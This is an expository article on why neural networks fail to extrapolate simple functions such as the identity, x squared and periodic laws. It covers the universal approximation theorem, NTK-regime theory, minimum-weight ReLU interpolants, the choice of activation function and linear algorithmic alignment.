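# Why neural networks fail to extrapolate simple arithmetic and physical laws

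## What does it mean for a neural network to extrapolate?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets from examples. Statisticians call prediction within the range of the data interpolation, and prediction beyond it extrapolation. A network can closely match almost any smooth relation between input and output within the range of its examples, but it often extrapolates badly, even when the relation is as simple as squaring a number or the pull of a star on a planet. A child who can multiply small numbers on paper can multiply large ones by the same rule. Researchers have asked since the early 1990s why a network that fits small products very well does not do the same. The answer bears on how far an engineer can trust a network in conditions its training data did not cover, and on whether a close fit is any evidence that training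 has found the rule behind the data.

### The identity function

One of the simplest rules a network could learn is to return its input unchanged. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks, called autoencoders, to do this. Each network took in one number, passed it through three intermediate ("hidden") layers of eight units, and output one number.

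A unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable weight, adds up the products, subtracts an adjustable threshold, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. With inputs x, weights w, threshold θ and activation function σ, it computes σ(w·x − θ). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of layers of such units, with each layer feeding the next. Without the activation function, the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and the network could only represent straight lines. Two common activation functions are tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

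Gradient descent trains a network from random starting weights. In each round, the computer runs some examples through the network, measures the squared difference between the outputs and the right answers, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that would shrink that difference. Trask and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on numbers between −5 and 5, so no number outside that interval influenced the weights. They then tested the networks on numbers from −20 to 20. They trained 100 networks for each activation function to reduce the effect of the random starting weights, and kept everything else the same across activation functions.

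The networks reproduced their inputs between −5 and 5, but their average error climbed steeply on both sides of that range. For scale, on a harder test covering every integer from −1000 to 1000, a network that always answered 0 would be off by 500 on average.

| Activation function | Shape | Mean absolute error, −1000 to 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardtanh | straight line, cut off at −1 and 1 | 495.47 |
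| Tanh | S-curve between −1 and 1 | 493.65 |
| Sigmoid | S-curve between 0 and 1 | 493.15 |
| ReLU | zero, then a straight line | 83.63 |
| PReLU | ReLU with an adjustable slope below zero | 14.66 |
| None | straight line | below 0.0001 |

The more sharply an activation function bends, the worse the network extrapolates. With an S-shaped activation function, the network's output is a weighted sum of eight numbers that each stay within a fixed range, so it has to level off. An average error of 493.65 is about what one gets from an output that levels off between 6 and 7 on the positive side and between −6 and −7 on the negative side, just past the edge of the data. The average error for ReLU is harder to interpret because it could come from all 100 networks extrapolating along slightly wrong straight lines or from a minority of runs that failed outright.

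A ReLU network can reproduce its input exactly, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) for every number x. Two ReLU units compute the two terms, later layers can pass both along unchanged because neither is negative, and the output layer subtracts. Eight units per layer are more than enough for this, yet the ReLU networks missed by 83.63 on average. Trask and colleagues describe failures of this kind as closer to memorisation than to systematic abstraction. "Memorisation" seems too strong, because ordinary networks in the same paper were almost perfect on sums they had not seen before, provided the values stayed within the training range, and a lookup table could not do that.

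Earlier networks also had difficulty with the identity function. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, ran simulations with this function and found that the encoding of the input number markedly affects how well a network extrapolates.

### The training support

"Outside the range of the data" needs a sharper definition, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, supply one. Let D be the training support, the set of inputs that can turn up as training examples. Let X be the larger set of inputs one cares about, g the true function, f the trained network, and ℓ a loss function, which is a rule for scoring the gap between two answers. Pick a distribution P over the inputs that lie in X but outside D. The extrapolation error is then

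E over x drawn from P of ℓ(f(x), g(x)),

the average penalty on inputs that could not have occurred in training. For Trask and colleagues D is the interval from −5 to 5. A number such as 3.7182 may never have come up during the 10,000 rounds, but it lies in D, so a prediction for it counts as interpolation.

Under this definition, the measured error also depends heavily on P. If the tanh networks do flatten out near 6.6, their average error is about 6 for inputs between 5 and 20, and nearly 500 for inputs up to 1000. A report that a network "extrapolates with small error" therefore means little unless it gives the range of test inputs.

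An input can fall outside the training support even when its values are no larger than those in the training data. In *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one time step to the next, on a simulated oscillator under a steady periodic push. The network fitted the training stretch closely, but when they changed the strength and frequency of the push, its predictions drifted out of step with the oscillator, although the equation of motion stayed the same. By then the network was working from its own earlier predictions, so errors could also have accumulated without a change in the push, and this single example doesn't show how much of the drift the new push caused.

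### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Readers who have met neural networks before may have heard that they can represent any function. The source of this claim is the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different versions around 1990. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, gave a particularly clean one. Take a network with a single hidden layer of k units, which computes

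f(x) = β₁σ(w₁·x − θ₁) + … + βₖσ(wₖ·x − θₖ).

For any continuous function g, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any positive tolerance, there is a number of units k and a setting of the weights and thresholds that keeps f within the tolerance of g everywhere on K. Under mild conditions on σ, this holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them; Leshno and colleagues remark that their paper does not concern learning. The theorem also guarantees nothing outside K, the set on which the network approximates the function. Consider the function that returns x between −5 and 5, 5 for anything larger, and −5 for anything smaller. It is continuous, so the theorem covers it just as it covers the identity function. A network that approximates this function and one that approximates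 the identity on a wider set can agree as closely as one likes on every example between −5 and 5.

The proof contains a recipe that makes the gap concrete for y = x². It relies on the fact that a smooth curve, looked at closely enough around a point where it bends, is nearly a parabola. With tanh as the activation function and a small number h, three units are enough:

N(x) = [tanh(0.5 + hx) − 2 tanh(0.5) + tanh(0.5 − hx)] / (h² · tanh″(0.5)),

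where tanh″(0.5), the second derivative, is about −0.727. With h = 0.01 this little network stays within 0.03 of x² everywhere between −5 and 5. At x = 20 it gives 393 in place of 400. At x = 100 it gives about 6,620 in place of 10,000, and no input whatever takes it above roughly 12,700. A smaller h pushes the trouble further out but never removes it, and the price is paid in the weights: the two outer units already have output weights of nearly 14,000 in size, and these grow as 1/h². Cardell (1994), in *Why Some Feedforward Networks Cannot Learn Some Polynomials*, reported the same symptom in networks fitted to polynomials, where the estimated weights became unbounded and followed no unique pattern. So one cannot expect to open up such a network and find the square sitting there. Oddly, a unit whose activation function is x² itself would compute the square exactly for every input, and it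 is the kind of unit that the theorem rules out, because a single layer of such units can produce nothing except polynomials of degree two or less.

Before this proof, Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, had examined a fault-diagnosis task in which MLPs behaved anomalously. They blamed a mismatch between application and technique rather than any deficiency in the network. MLPs, they argued, suit applications that require only interpolation, not those that also require extrapolation. Later papers tend to cite this work for the claim that networks fail on polynomials, which is not its subject. The usual reference for polynomials is Haley and Soloway (1992), whom Xu and colleagues credit with an early demonstration that MLPs do not extrapolate even simple ones.

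### Leaving the range and leaving the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation differently. They say that a network interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training examples and extrapolates when it falls outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all; in the plane, it is the region a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose. They conclude that learning in high dimension always counts as extrapolation, which seems to leave no separate problem of extrapolation to study.

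Balestriero and colleagues then point to a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lands outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. Taken at face value, that means some eleven trillion examples for d = 100, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. The same thing happens in the internal representations that a trained network computes from images. When they picked 10 of the 512 numbers in such a representation, over 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 of the 512, the share was 14 per cent for handwritten digits and 1 per cent or less for two collections of photographs. They argue that deployed networks therefore extrapolate all the time, and that extrapolation does not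 predict failure, since image classifiers still work very well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had pointed out a year earlier that in high dimension even test data from the training distribution fall outside the hull, because most of a region's volume lies near its boundary.

None of this applies to the failure on the identity function. With a single number as input, the hull of the training examples is the interval from the smallest to the largest. After 1,000 random draws from −5 to 5, the chance that the next draw falls outside that interval is 2 in 1,001. The number 20, however, lies outside because no amount of sampling from −5 to 5 could produce it. A test photograph usually comes from the same source as the training photographs, so it may lie outside the hull of the sample but is still inside the training support. Balestriero and colleagues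 show that hull membership is a poor guide to performance and call for geometric definitions that line up better with it, but they do not show that leaving the support is harmless.

With several inputs, a point can lie inside the support of the training distribution but outside the convex hull of the training data, or the reverse. A vector of a hundred numbers can have every entry between −5 and 5, the training range, and still lie outside the hull of a million training vectors. If the training numbers come from −5 to −1 and from 1 to 5, then 0 lies inside the hull but outside the support. An input with an entry larger than any in the training data always lies outside the hull, so leaving the numerical range is a stricter condition than leaving the hull.

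Another weakness of the hull is that it depends on the coordinates. The point halfway between two others along a curved wire usually lies off the straight line joining them, so it is inside their hull when position is measured along the wire but outside it in ordinary space. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of some image classifiers to eight, and even to four, without losing accuracy. In the compressed coordinates, most test images fell inside the hull. He also found that closeness to the training examples tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. His networks were small and the images simple, so this may not carry over to larger systems. By his measure, though, the number 20 is clearly extrapolation, because its nearest possible training example is 15 units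 away.

### Short laws

Every function that agrees with the data on the training support is a candidate, but people shown the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) readily pick y = x², largely because it is short. A function's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A table of the squares of the first million whole numbers has millions of digits, but a one-line program prints it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The constant hardly matters for a long table, but it can outweigh the length of a formula as short as x², and no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general. Even so, some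 differences in length are large enough to be useful. The networks of Trask and colleagues need up to 169 adjustable numbers to imitate the identity function, "return x", which takes a few characters of code and is right for every input. The version that stops at 5 and −5 fits the training data equally well but takes longer to write, so a learner that always chose the shortest program consistent with its data would choose the identity. The squared error that gradient descent reduces contains no term for length, so a trained network's inductive bias, meaning its preference among the candidates, must come from the activation function, the starting weights and the small steps of gradient descent.

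## What does a ReLU network do outside its training range, and why?

The graph of a ReLU unit with one input is flat on one side of a point and a sloping straight line on the other. A network adds up many such graphs, so its graph is a chain of straight segments. With one hidden layer, each unit contributes at most one bend. Such a network fits y = x² with short straight segments that follow the curve.

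Suppose a ReLU network is trained on y = x² up to x = 2, and the last segment of its fit runs from 1.8 to 2. The parabola passes through 3.24 and 4 at those points, so a segment that joins them has slope (4 − 3.24)/0.2 = 3.8. If the network has no more bends, it keeps that slope for all larger x. At x = 10 it gives 4 + 3.8 × 8 = 34.4, but the correct value is 100.

Shorter segments hardly reduce the error. With a last segment of width h, the prediction at a distance t past the data is too low by t² + ht. In the example that is 64 + 1.6 = 65.6. More data below 2 can reduce the 1.6 but not the 64, which is how far the parabola has risen above its tangent at 2.

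This example assumes that the last segment ends on the curve and that no bend lies beyond the data, but the architecture guarantees neither. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation*, prove that for any finite set of data points with one input, there is a ReLU network that passes through all of them and stays constant before the first and after the last. Such a network would output 4 at x = 10. A network with enough units could also bend at 3, 4, 5 and so on, and follow the parabola to 10 or to a million. Which of these networks results depends on how training works.

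### Very wide networks

Xu and colleagues work out that choice for an idealised network in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Each weight then moves so little that the output changes in proportion to the changes in the weights. The trained network takes the form

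f(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + β₂φ₂(x) + …,

an infinite sum in which the random starting weights fix the functions φ, and only the coefficients β depend on the data. Many sets of coefficients fit every training example exactly. Gradient descent arrives at the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is the solution of a standard statistical method called kernel regression.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the functions φ are simple. Each hidden unit has random starting weights w and a random constant b, and it is on when w·x + b is at least zero and off otherwise. Its functions φ are linear in x while it is on and zero while it is off, so f can only curve where units are switching. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues follows from counting the units that still have to switch:

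1. Pick a direction v and move away from the origin, so that the input is x = tv with t growing.
2. A unit is on when t(w·v) + b ≥ 0, or, after dividing by t, when w·v + b/t ≥ 0. As t grows, b/t shrinks towards zero, and the sign of w·v alone decides whether the unit is on. That sign does not depend on t.
3. At distance t, the units that have not yet reached their final state are those for which b/t still outweighs w·v. Their share of all units is proportional to an angle, arctan(c/t) for some constant c, which shrinks like 1/t.
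4. Each unit in its final state contributes a linear function of t, and a sum of linear functions is linear.

If a ReLU unit has one input, and its weight w and bias b are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, its bend lies further than t from the origin with probability (2/π)·arctan(1/t). This probability is 50 per cent at t = 1, 6.3 per cent at t = 10 and 0.6 per cent at t = 100.

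The theorem states that f((t + h)v) − f(tv) approaches βᵥ·h as t grows, for every step h > 0. The constant βᵥ is the slope in direction v, and it depends on the training data. A distance of order 1/ε from the origin is enough to bring the network's measured slope within ε of βᵥ. Each direction from the origin has its own slope, so a network with one input has two, one to the left and one to the right.

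Every finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must end in straight lines. But the last bend can be arbitrarily far away, so a network could still follow the parabola to a million. The argument also doesn't apply to an infinitely wide network, which can have infinitely many bends. Theorem 1 covers the infinitely wide case and adds a rate at which the network approaches a straight line. That rate includes an unspecified constant that depends on the data, so an engineer can't use the theorem to work out whether a given network straightens at 1.1 times its training range or at 50 times.

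### Checks on ordinary networks

Xu and colleagues therefore measured where a network's predictions start to follow a straight line. They trained networks of ordinary size, with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, on 20,000 examples of a simple nonlinear function with one, two or eight inputs. The training data lay close to the origin, for instance between −1 and 1 in each input. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each, and fitted a straight line to those 100. The predictions ran from the edge of the training data to about ten times the training range beyond it.

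They scored the fit with R², the share of the variation in the predictions that a straight line accounts for. More than 96 per cent of the scores were above 0.99. (The main text of the paper has "always", but the appendix gives the 96 per cent.) Between 1 and 11, y = x² would score about 0.96 and y = √x about 0.98. Nearly all the predictions were straighter than these curves, but a score just above 0.99 still leaves room for a slight bend.

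The errors are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested the networks on inputs up to 2, 5 and 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, |x₁| + |x₂| + …. This function has a kink wherever an input changes sign but is a straight line along every ray from the origin. Theorem 1 predicts this pattern. Networks also extrapolated linear functions well, provided the training data covered enough directions, a condition discussed in the next section.

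The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of infinite width, trained on squared error. The networks in the experiments were finite, sometimes deeper, and trained with ordinary step sizes, so the evidence that Theorem 1 describes them is empirical.

### The network with the smallest weights

For networks with one input, studying weight decay is another way to find out which function training selects, and it also predicts the slope. Weight decay is the common practice of adding a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the training error. If the penalty is very small and training reaches the minimum, the result is close to the interpolant (a function that passes through every data point) with the smallest weights.

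A penalty on the squared weights of a ReLU network amounts to a penalty on bending. A hidden unit that contributes a·max(0, wx − θ) to the output changes the output's slope by |a|·|w| at its bend. Doubling w and θ while halving a leaves the function unchanged, so many different weights produce the same bend. Among these, the penalty (a² + w²)/2 is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |a|·|w|, the change in slope. Summed over all units, the smallest penalty for a given function is therefore roughly the total amount by which its slope changes.

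Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove the exact formula:

cost(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change in slope, and the other term is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right. Savarese and colleagues also show that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines minimises this cost, provided the two outer lines have the right slopes.

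For y = x² sampled every 0.2 from −2 to 2, the slopes of the lines joining the points run from −3.8 to 3.8, a total change of 7.6, and the two end slopes sum to zero. Any bend after the last point adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the network with the lowest penalty continues at slope 3.8 and gives 34.4 at x = 10. A network that turns flat at both ends would have to change its slope by another 7.6, which would double its penalty.

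If the data run only from 1 to 2, the formula no longer determines a single final slope. The lines joining the data points have slopes from 2.2 to 3.8, a total change of 1.6, but the end slopes add up to 6. Making the outer lines less steep lowers the penalty to 3.8 at best, and any final slope between 1.6 and 3.8 can achieve this. Predictions at x = 10 with this minimum penalty range from 16.8 to 34.4, all far below the true value of 100.

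Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, removes this ambiguity by giving the network an extra linear term, ax + b, that carries no penalty. This term is not standard in practice, but it simplifies the mathematics because the penalty then depends only on the total change in slope. Hanin proves that every interpolant with the smallest penalty continues the straight line through the last two data points, and the line through the first two on the other side. For data ending at 1.8 and 2, the slope beyond them is exactly 3.8, wherever the data begin. Where the data bend upwards at two neighbouring points, the network may still follow any of a range of upward-bending paths just below the line joining them.

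The last two data points therefore determine everything the network predicts beyond the data. If the value at 2 is too high by 0.01 and the value at 1.8 is too low by 0.01, the slope becomes 3.9 and the prediction at 10 rises to 35.2. If the two points were only 0.01 apart, the same errors would change the slope by 2. So a network that fits noisy data exactly can extrapolate worse when its data are denser.

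Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent reaches the interpolant that needs the smallest weights, but leaves this as an open problem. He does cite a result that gradient descent with random noise added to the training answers favours the same functions. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a very small weight penalty. Both networks reached the smallest possible weight size, 4.35, but they computed different functions between the points, as the theory allows. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019) derive a corresponding measure for functions of several inputs, using high-order derivatives of the function added up over flat slices of the input space.

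This theory describes a different network from the one in the NTK regime. In that regime, the bends stay where the random starting weights put them, and training changes only their sizes. It keeps the sum of the squared sizes small, which favours many slight bends. Under a weight penalty, the bends can move and the penalty depends on the sum of their absolute sizes, so it penalises a few sharp bends no more than many slight ones with the same total size. The two networks can follow different paths between data points and continue with different slopes, but both end in a straight line.

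### Measurements on x squared

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) studied how ReLU networks place their linear segments along the parabola y = x². They trained networks with a fixed number of hidden units, enough for at most twelve bends, on 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced examples between −3 and 3. They counted a bend as usable if the slope changed there by more than 0.05. The networks had 10, 10, 11 and 12 usable bends, respectively, and the error fell from 0.399 with 5 examples to 0.052 with 150. Two more bends can't account for an eightfold improvement, so most of it came from better placement of the bends the network already had.

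They also compared trained networks with the best possible approximation by straight segments. A curve with second derivative f″ departs from the line joining two of its points, a distance h apart, by up to f″h²/8, with the largest gap in the middle. Shifting the line by half that gap balances the errors and reduces the maximum to f″h²/16, the smallest possible with equal segments. For x², where f″ = 2, these errors are h²/4 and h²/8.

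Rocha and colleagues trained 24 networks, three at each of eight widths. Every network had a larger maximum error than f″h²/16, by a factor of between 1.3 and 14.9, and 23 of the 24 also exceeded f″h²/8, which is the error of the map that joins the samples with straight lines. So f″h²/8 is not an upper limit on a trained network's error. A real network's last segment need not end exactly on the curve, and its slope beyond x = 2 will not be exactly 3.8.

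The effect on extrapolation is small compared with the error that any straight line makes. The parabola y = x² has slope 6 at x = 3, the right edge of training data that run from −3 to 3. A ReLU network that continues with about that slope predicts roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6 and 51 instead of 100 at x = 10.

### Other activation functions

Networks with S-shaped activation functions level off instead of growing. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 sigmoid units on x² between −3 and 3. Far from the data, its output settled near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other. Both levels are above 9, the value of x² at the edge of the data, because the units reach their limits one after another and the output keeps rising until the last one does. The two levels differ because different units are active at the two ends.

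The levelling off happens at any depth. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove this for tanh and sigmoid networks with one input. In the first layer, each unit's weighted input grows linearly with x, and tanh(z) lies within 2e^(−2|z|) of −1 or 1, so the unit's output approaches a constant exponentially fast. The second layer receives constants plus an exponentially small remainder, so its outputs also approach constants, and the same holds for every later layer, including the output.

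Dakhmouche and Gorji describe this flattening as convergence at the border of the training domain, but their proof only shows that it happens as x goes to infinity, at a speed that depends on the weights. A network can be far from flat at the border. The three-unit tanh network for x², which has hand-picked weights, is still climbing at x = 100, whereas the tanh networks that Trask and colleagues trained apparently levelled off just outside the data. The flattening follows from the activation function, but how soon it happens seems to depend on training.

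GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in the transformers behind current language models. It computes xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A single GELU unit is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, but the GELU network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² grew on both sides. A unit with a positive input weight grows to the right and a unit with a negative one grows to the left, and fitting a symmetric function such as x² generally takes both kinds.

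Of this network's 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Together they gave the network a slope of 5.50 on the far right and −5.93 on the far left. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks of various widths, 14 had outputs that grew on both sides. The exception ended training with only positive input weights, and its output flattened on the left. It also fitted worse than the other networks of its width. Up to x = 6, the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so a test that stopped there would make it look like the best extrapolator of the three. Far out, it falls behind the parabola in the same way as the ReLU network.

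All of these networks have one input and an unrestricted output. Networks with many inputs can behave differently. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who tested convolutional and transformer networks on eight datasets that differed from the training data. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards a constant, close to the single answer that would minimise the average training error. Rocha and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within bounds. Their claim that outputs grow without limit covers only networks that predict an unrestricted number and have no such layers.

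A network can extrapolate well if its activation function suits the target. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated sums of tanh functions well when the training range was wide enough to show where those functions level off, but they did not extrapolate other functions. Networks with the activation function x² extrapolated quadratic functions with one hidden layer but failed with three. Each layer squares combinations of the previous layer's outputs, so three hidden layers can produce powers up to the eighth. Any powers above the second that remain after training dominate further out, however small they are between −1 and 1.

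Periodic functions show the failure particularly clearly. Outside its training range, a ReLU network trained on a few cycles of a cosine continues in a straight line and a tanh network levels off at a constant, so neither continues the wave. In 2020, Ziyin and colleagues proposed x + sin²(x) as an alternative activation function. Its slope, 1 + sin(2x), is never negative, so the function never decreases, and it keeps oscillating around a rising straight line however large x gets.

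A network with such units can continue a periodic function, but only if training finds the right frequency. If the frequency is wrong by 1 per cent, the prediction is half a cycle out after 50 cycles, so it peaks where the true function has a trough. Xu and colleagues also found networks with a plain cosine activation hard to train on many input variables, so they tested them on cosine targets with only one or two, and reported only the networks that fitted the training data.

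### Would more varied building blocks help?

Dakhmouche and Gorji offer a general explanation of why formulas extrapolate and networks do not. Almost every function with an explicit formula, including a neural network, satisfies a differential equation built from polynomials. The sine function, for example, satisfies y″ = −y. They call one function simpler than another if its equation takes fewer bits to write down, and they judge extrapolation by how well a model does on simple functions. They claim that a model extrapolates poorly when its building blocks are too alike, meaning that the blocks' equations have the same order (the highest derivative in them) or the same algebraic type.

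Their first proposition, meant to support this, is that if the building blocks lack variety, some smooth function nearly matches the data yet lies arbitrarily far from everything the model can represent. But the proof counts blocks as lacking variety only if they all satisfy a single linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whatever their weights. Sigmoid units share no such equation, because its solutions would form a small family made up of exponentials, waves and polynomials, and the universal approximation theorem rules out any such limit for sums of sigmoid units. The proposition therefore does not apply to the networks whose failure it is supposed to explain.

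The result that tanh and sigmoid networks level off does apply to them, but it also applies to the remedy. Dakhmouche and Gorji replace the ordinary network with a weighted sum of smaller networks of different depths, so that the equations of the parts have different orders. They use sigmoid units throughout, in small networks of three layers with 16 units each. Every part levels off, so the sum does too, and the new network cannot continue a sine wave or a parabola indefinitely any more than the old one could. They tested both kinds of network just outside the training range and measured the mean squared error:

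| Target function | Ordinary network | Sum of networks of different depths |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| A more complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The large gain on the sine is relative to a weak baseline. The sine never exceeds 1 in size, so a network that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of at most 1, and the ordinary network did worse than that. On the quadratic, the new network reduced the error by about a third. On tanh, the only target that levels off, it had four times the ordinary network's error. Dakhmouche and Gorji don't report the spread between runs, which matters with networks this small because the random starting weights can change the result a good deal.

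They also trained both networks on 2,500 samples from a record of electricity measurements and averaged the results over three runs. The new network reduced the error by 23 per cent on the shortest of four forecasting windows, from 15.0 to 11.5, but by only 1 per cent on the longest, from 12.2 to 12.0. The longest window was four times the length of the shortest. This shrinking advantage is consistent with the new network staying close to the curve a little longer before it flattens, though three runs on a single data set are too few to be sure.

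## When does a network extrapolate correctly?

A ReLU network continues in straight lines beyond its training data, so it has the best chance of extrapolating a linear law, y = β·x, where β is a list of fixed coefficients, one per input. The lines then have the right shape, and only their slopes can be wrong. According to Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained in the NTK regime, gets every slope exactly right if its training set consists of d examples at right angles to one another and their opposites, where d is the number of inputs. For two inputs, the examples could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The trained network then computes β·x for every input, however far it is from the training data.

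The lemma holds because the contributions of opposite training inputs combine into a linear function. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …, where K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the new input x is to the training input xᵢ. Under a linear law, opposite inputs e and −e have opposite answers, so their weights are also opposite, and together they contribute a·[K(x, e) − K(x, −e)]. The lemma concerns ReLU units without thresholds, for which max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. For these units, K(x, e) is a multiple of x·e plus a curved part that is the same for e and −e. The curved parts cancel, so the prediction is linear. A linear function that is correct in d independent directions, where d is the input dimension, is correct everywhere.

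Xu and colleagues give a longer proof of the lemma. One step reorders a product of vectors in a way that is valid only for a single input, but the symmetry argument gives the same result without that step. They also ran the kernel regression on 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind and, in agreement with the lemma, found zero test error up to rounding.

Without thresholds, the output of a network with one hidden layer doubles whenever the input doubles. A single example therefore determines the prediction along the whole ray from the origin through it, so a distant point on the ray is no harder to predict than a near one. The lemma shows that the network also predicts correctly in the directions between the examples.

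### Training data in every direction

Real data rarely come in exact opposite pairs, so Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues instead requires the training support to contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a circle or square centred on the origin. Under this condition, the network's prediction at any input converges to β·x as the number of training examples grows.

The proof uses the fact that a batch of 2d random examples has a nonzero probability of lying close to a set that satisfies Lemma 1. As the sample grows, it contains more batches, so the probability that none of them does so shrinks towards zero. With 32 inputs, a batch has 64 examples, and the probability that all 64 lie close to such a set is tiny. The proof therefore does not show how many examples a network needs in practice.

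Ordinary networks did well with far fewer examples than that argument requires. Xu and colleagues trained finite ReLU networks on 10,000 examples of linear functions with 1, 2 or 32 inputs. The training inputs either filled a cube extending 5 or 10 from the origin in each direction or lay on the surface of a sphere with a radius of 5 or 10, and the test inputs extended to 20 or 50. The networks extrapolated well from both shapes, even though all the points on the sphere's surface are the same distance from the origin.

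They then removed directions from the data. In some runs they held the first input at 0.1 in every example, and in others they allowed only positive or only negative values for one or more inputs. The target was still linear and the amount of data was the same, but many of the networks extrapolated badly.

Training only on inputs of one sign can prevent correct extrapolation even when the network has just one input variable. Suppose the law is y = 2x and every training input is positive. A hidden unit with a negative weight and no threshold is inactive on all of them, so training never changes it. The idealised network then returns 2x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so at x = −10 it gives 0 instead of −20.

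Holding an input constant during training causes a different ambiguity. If the law is 3x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ is always 0.1, the formula 2x₂ + 0.3 fits the training data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the network's inductive bias. At x₁ = 20 the two formulas differ by 59.7.

A spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general, creates the same kind of gap. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, then 5x₁, 5x₂ and 3x₁ + 2x₂ all give the same values. The training data miss the directions that would distinguish them, such as a large x₁ with a small x₂. Some methods deal with spurious correlations by keeping only inputs whose relation to the answer is stable across several data sets, but Xu and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee correct extrapolation. If the answer is x₂², a network that correctly keeps x₂ and drops x₁ will still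 extrapolate in a straight line.

### Leaving only a linear function to learn

Few laws of interest are linear, but many consist of linear steps with a few nonlinear operations between them. Xu and colleagues propose building those operations into the network, or applying them to the input beforehand, so that the trained parts have only linear functions to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment. They hypothesize that if a network would compute the target with each of its MLPs replaced by a suitable linear function, then gradient descent can learn the target everywhere, to any desired accuracy, from at least one training set that covers less than the full range of inputs. They prove this only for one simple task. An earlier version of the idea, from several of the same researchers, concerned interpolation and allowed the trained parts to be nonlinear as long as they were easy to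 learn.

The matched activation functions of the previous section are the simplest example. A layer of units that square their input can compute any quadratic function of d inputs exactly, because every such function is a weighted sum of at most d squares. Training only has to find the weights. Three such layers have more nonlinear steps than the target, so training can leave a small x⁸ term. A term of 0.001·x⁸ is at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, but at x = 5 it is about 391, while x² is 25.

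Shortest paths are the standard example for larger networks. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as towns and roads, and here each edge has a length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node in rounds. If d[k][u] is the shortest distance to node u using at most k edges, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u, then

d[k][u] = min over neighbours v of ( d[k−1][v] + w(v, u) ).

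Suppose node T has two neighbours. A is 2 from the source and 4 from T, and B is 5 from the source and 2 from T. The candidate distances from the source to T are 2 + 4 = 6 and 5 + 2 = 7, and the algorithm keeps the smaller, 6.

A graph neural network also works in rounds. It stores some numbers for each node, and in every round it applies the same small MLP to each of the node's neighbours and combines the results, a step called aggregation. If it aggregates by taking the minimum, it matches Bellman–Ford once the MLP computes d + w, the sum of two of its inputs. That function is linear, so the network can extrapolate it to longer edges. Xu and colleagues note that the network also doesn't have to learn the loops, because its rounds supply them.

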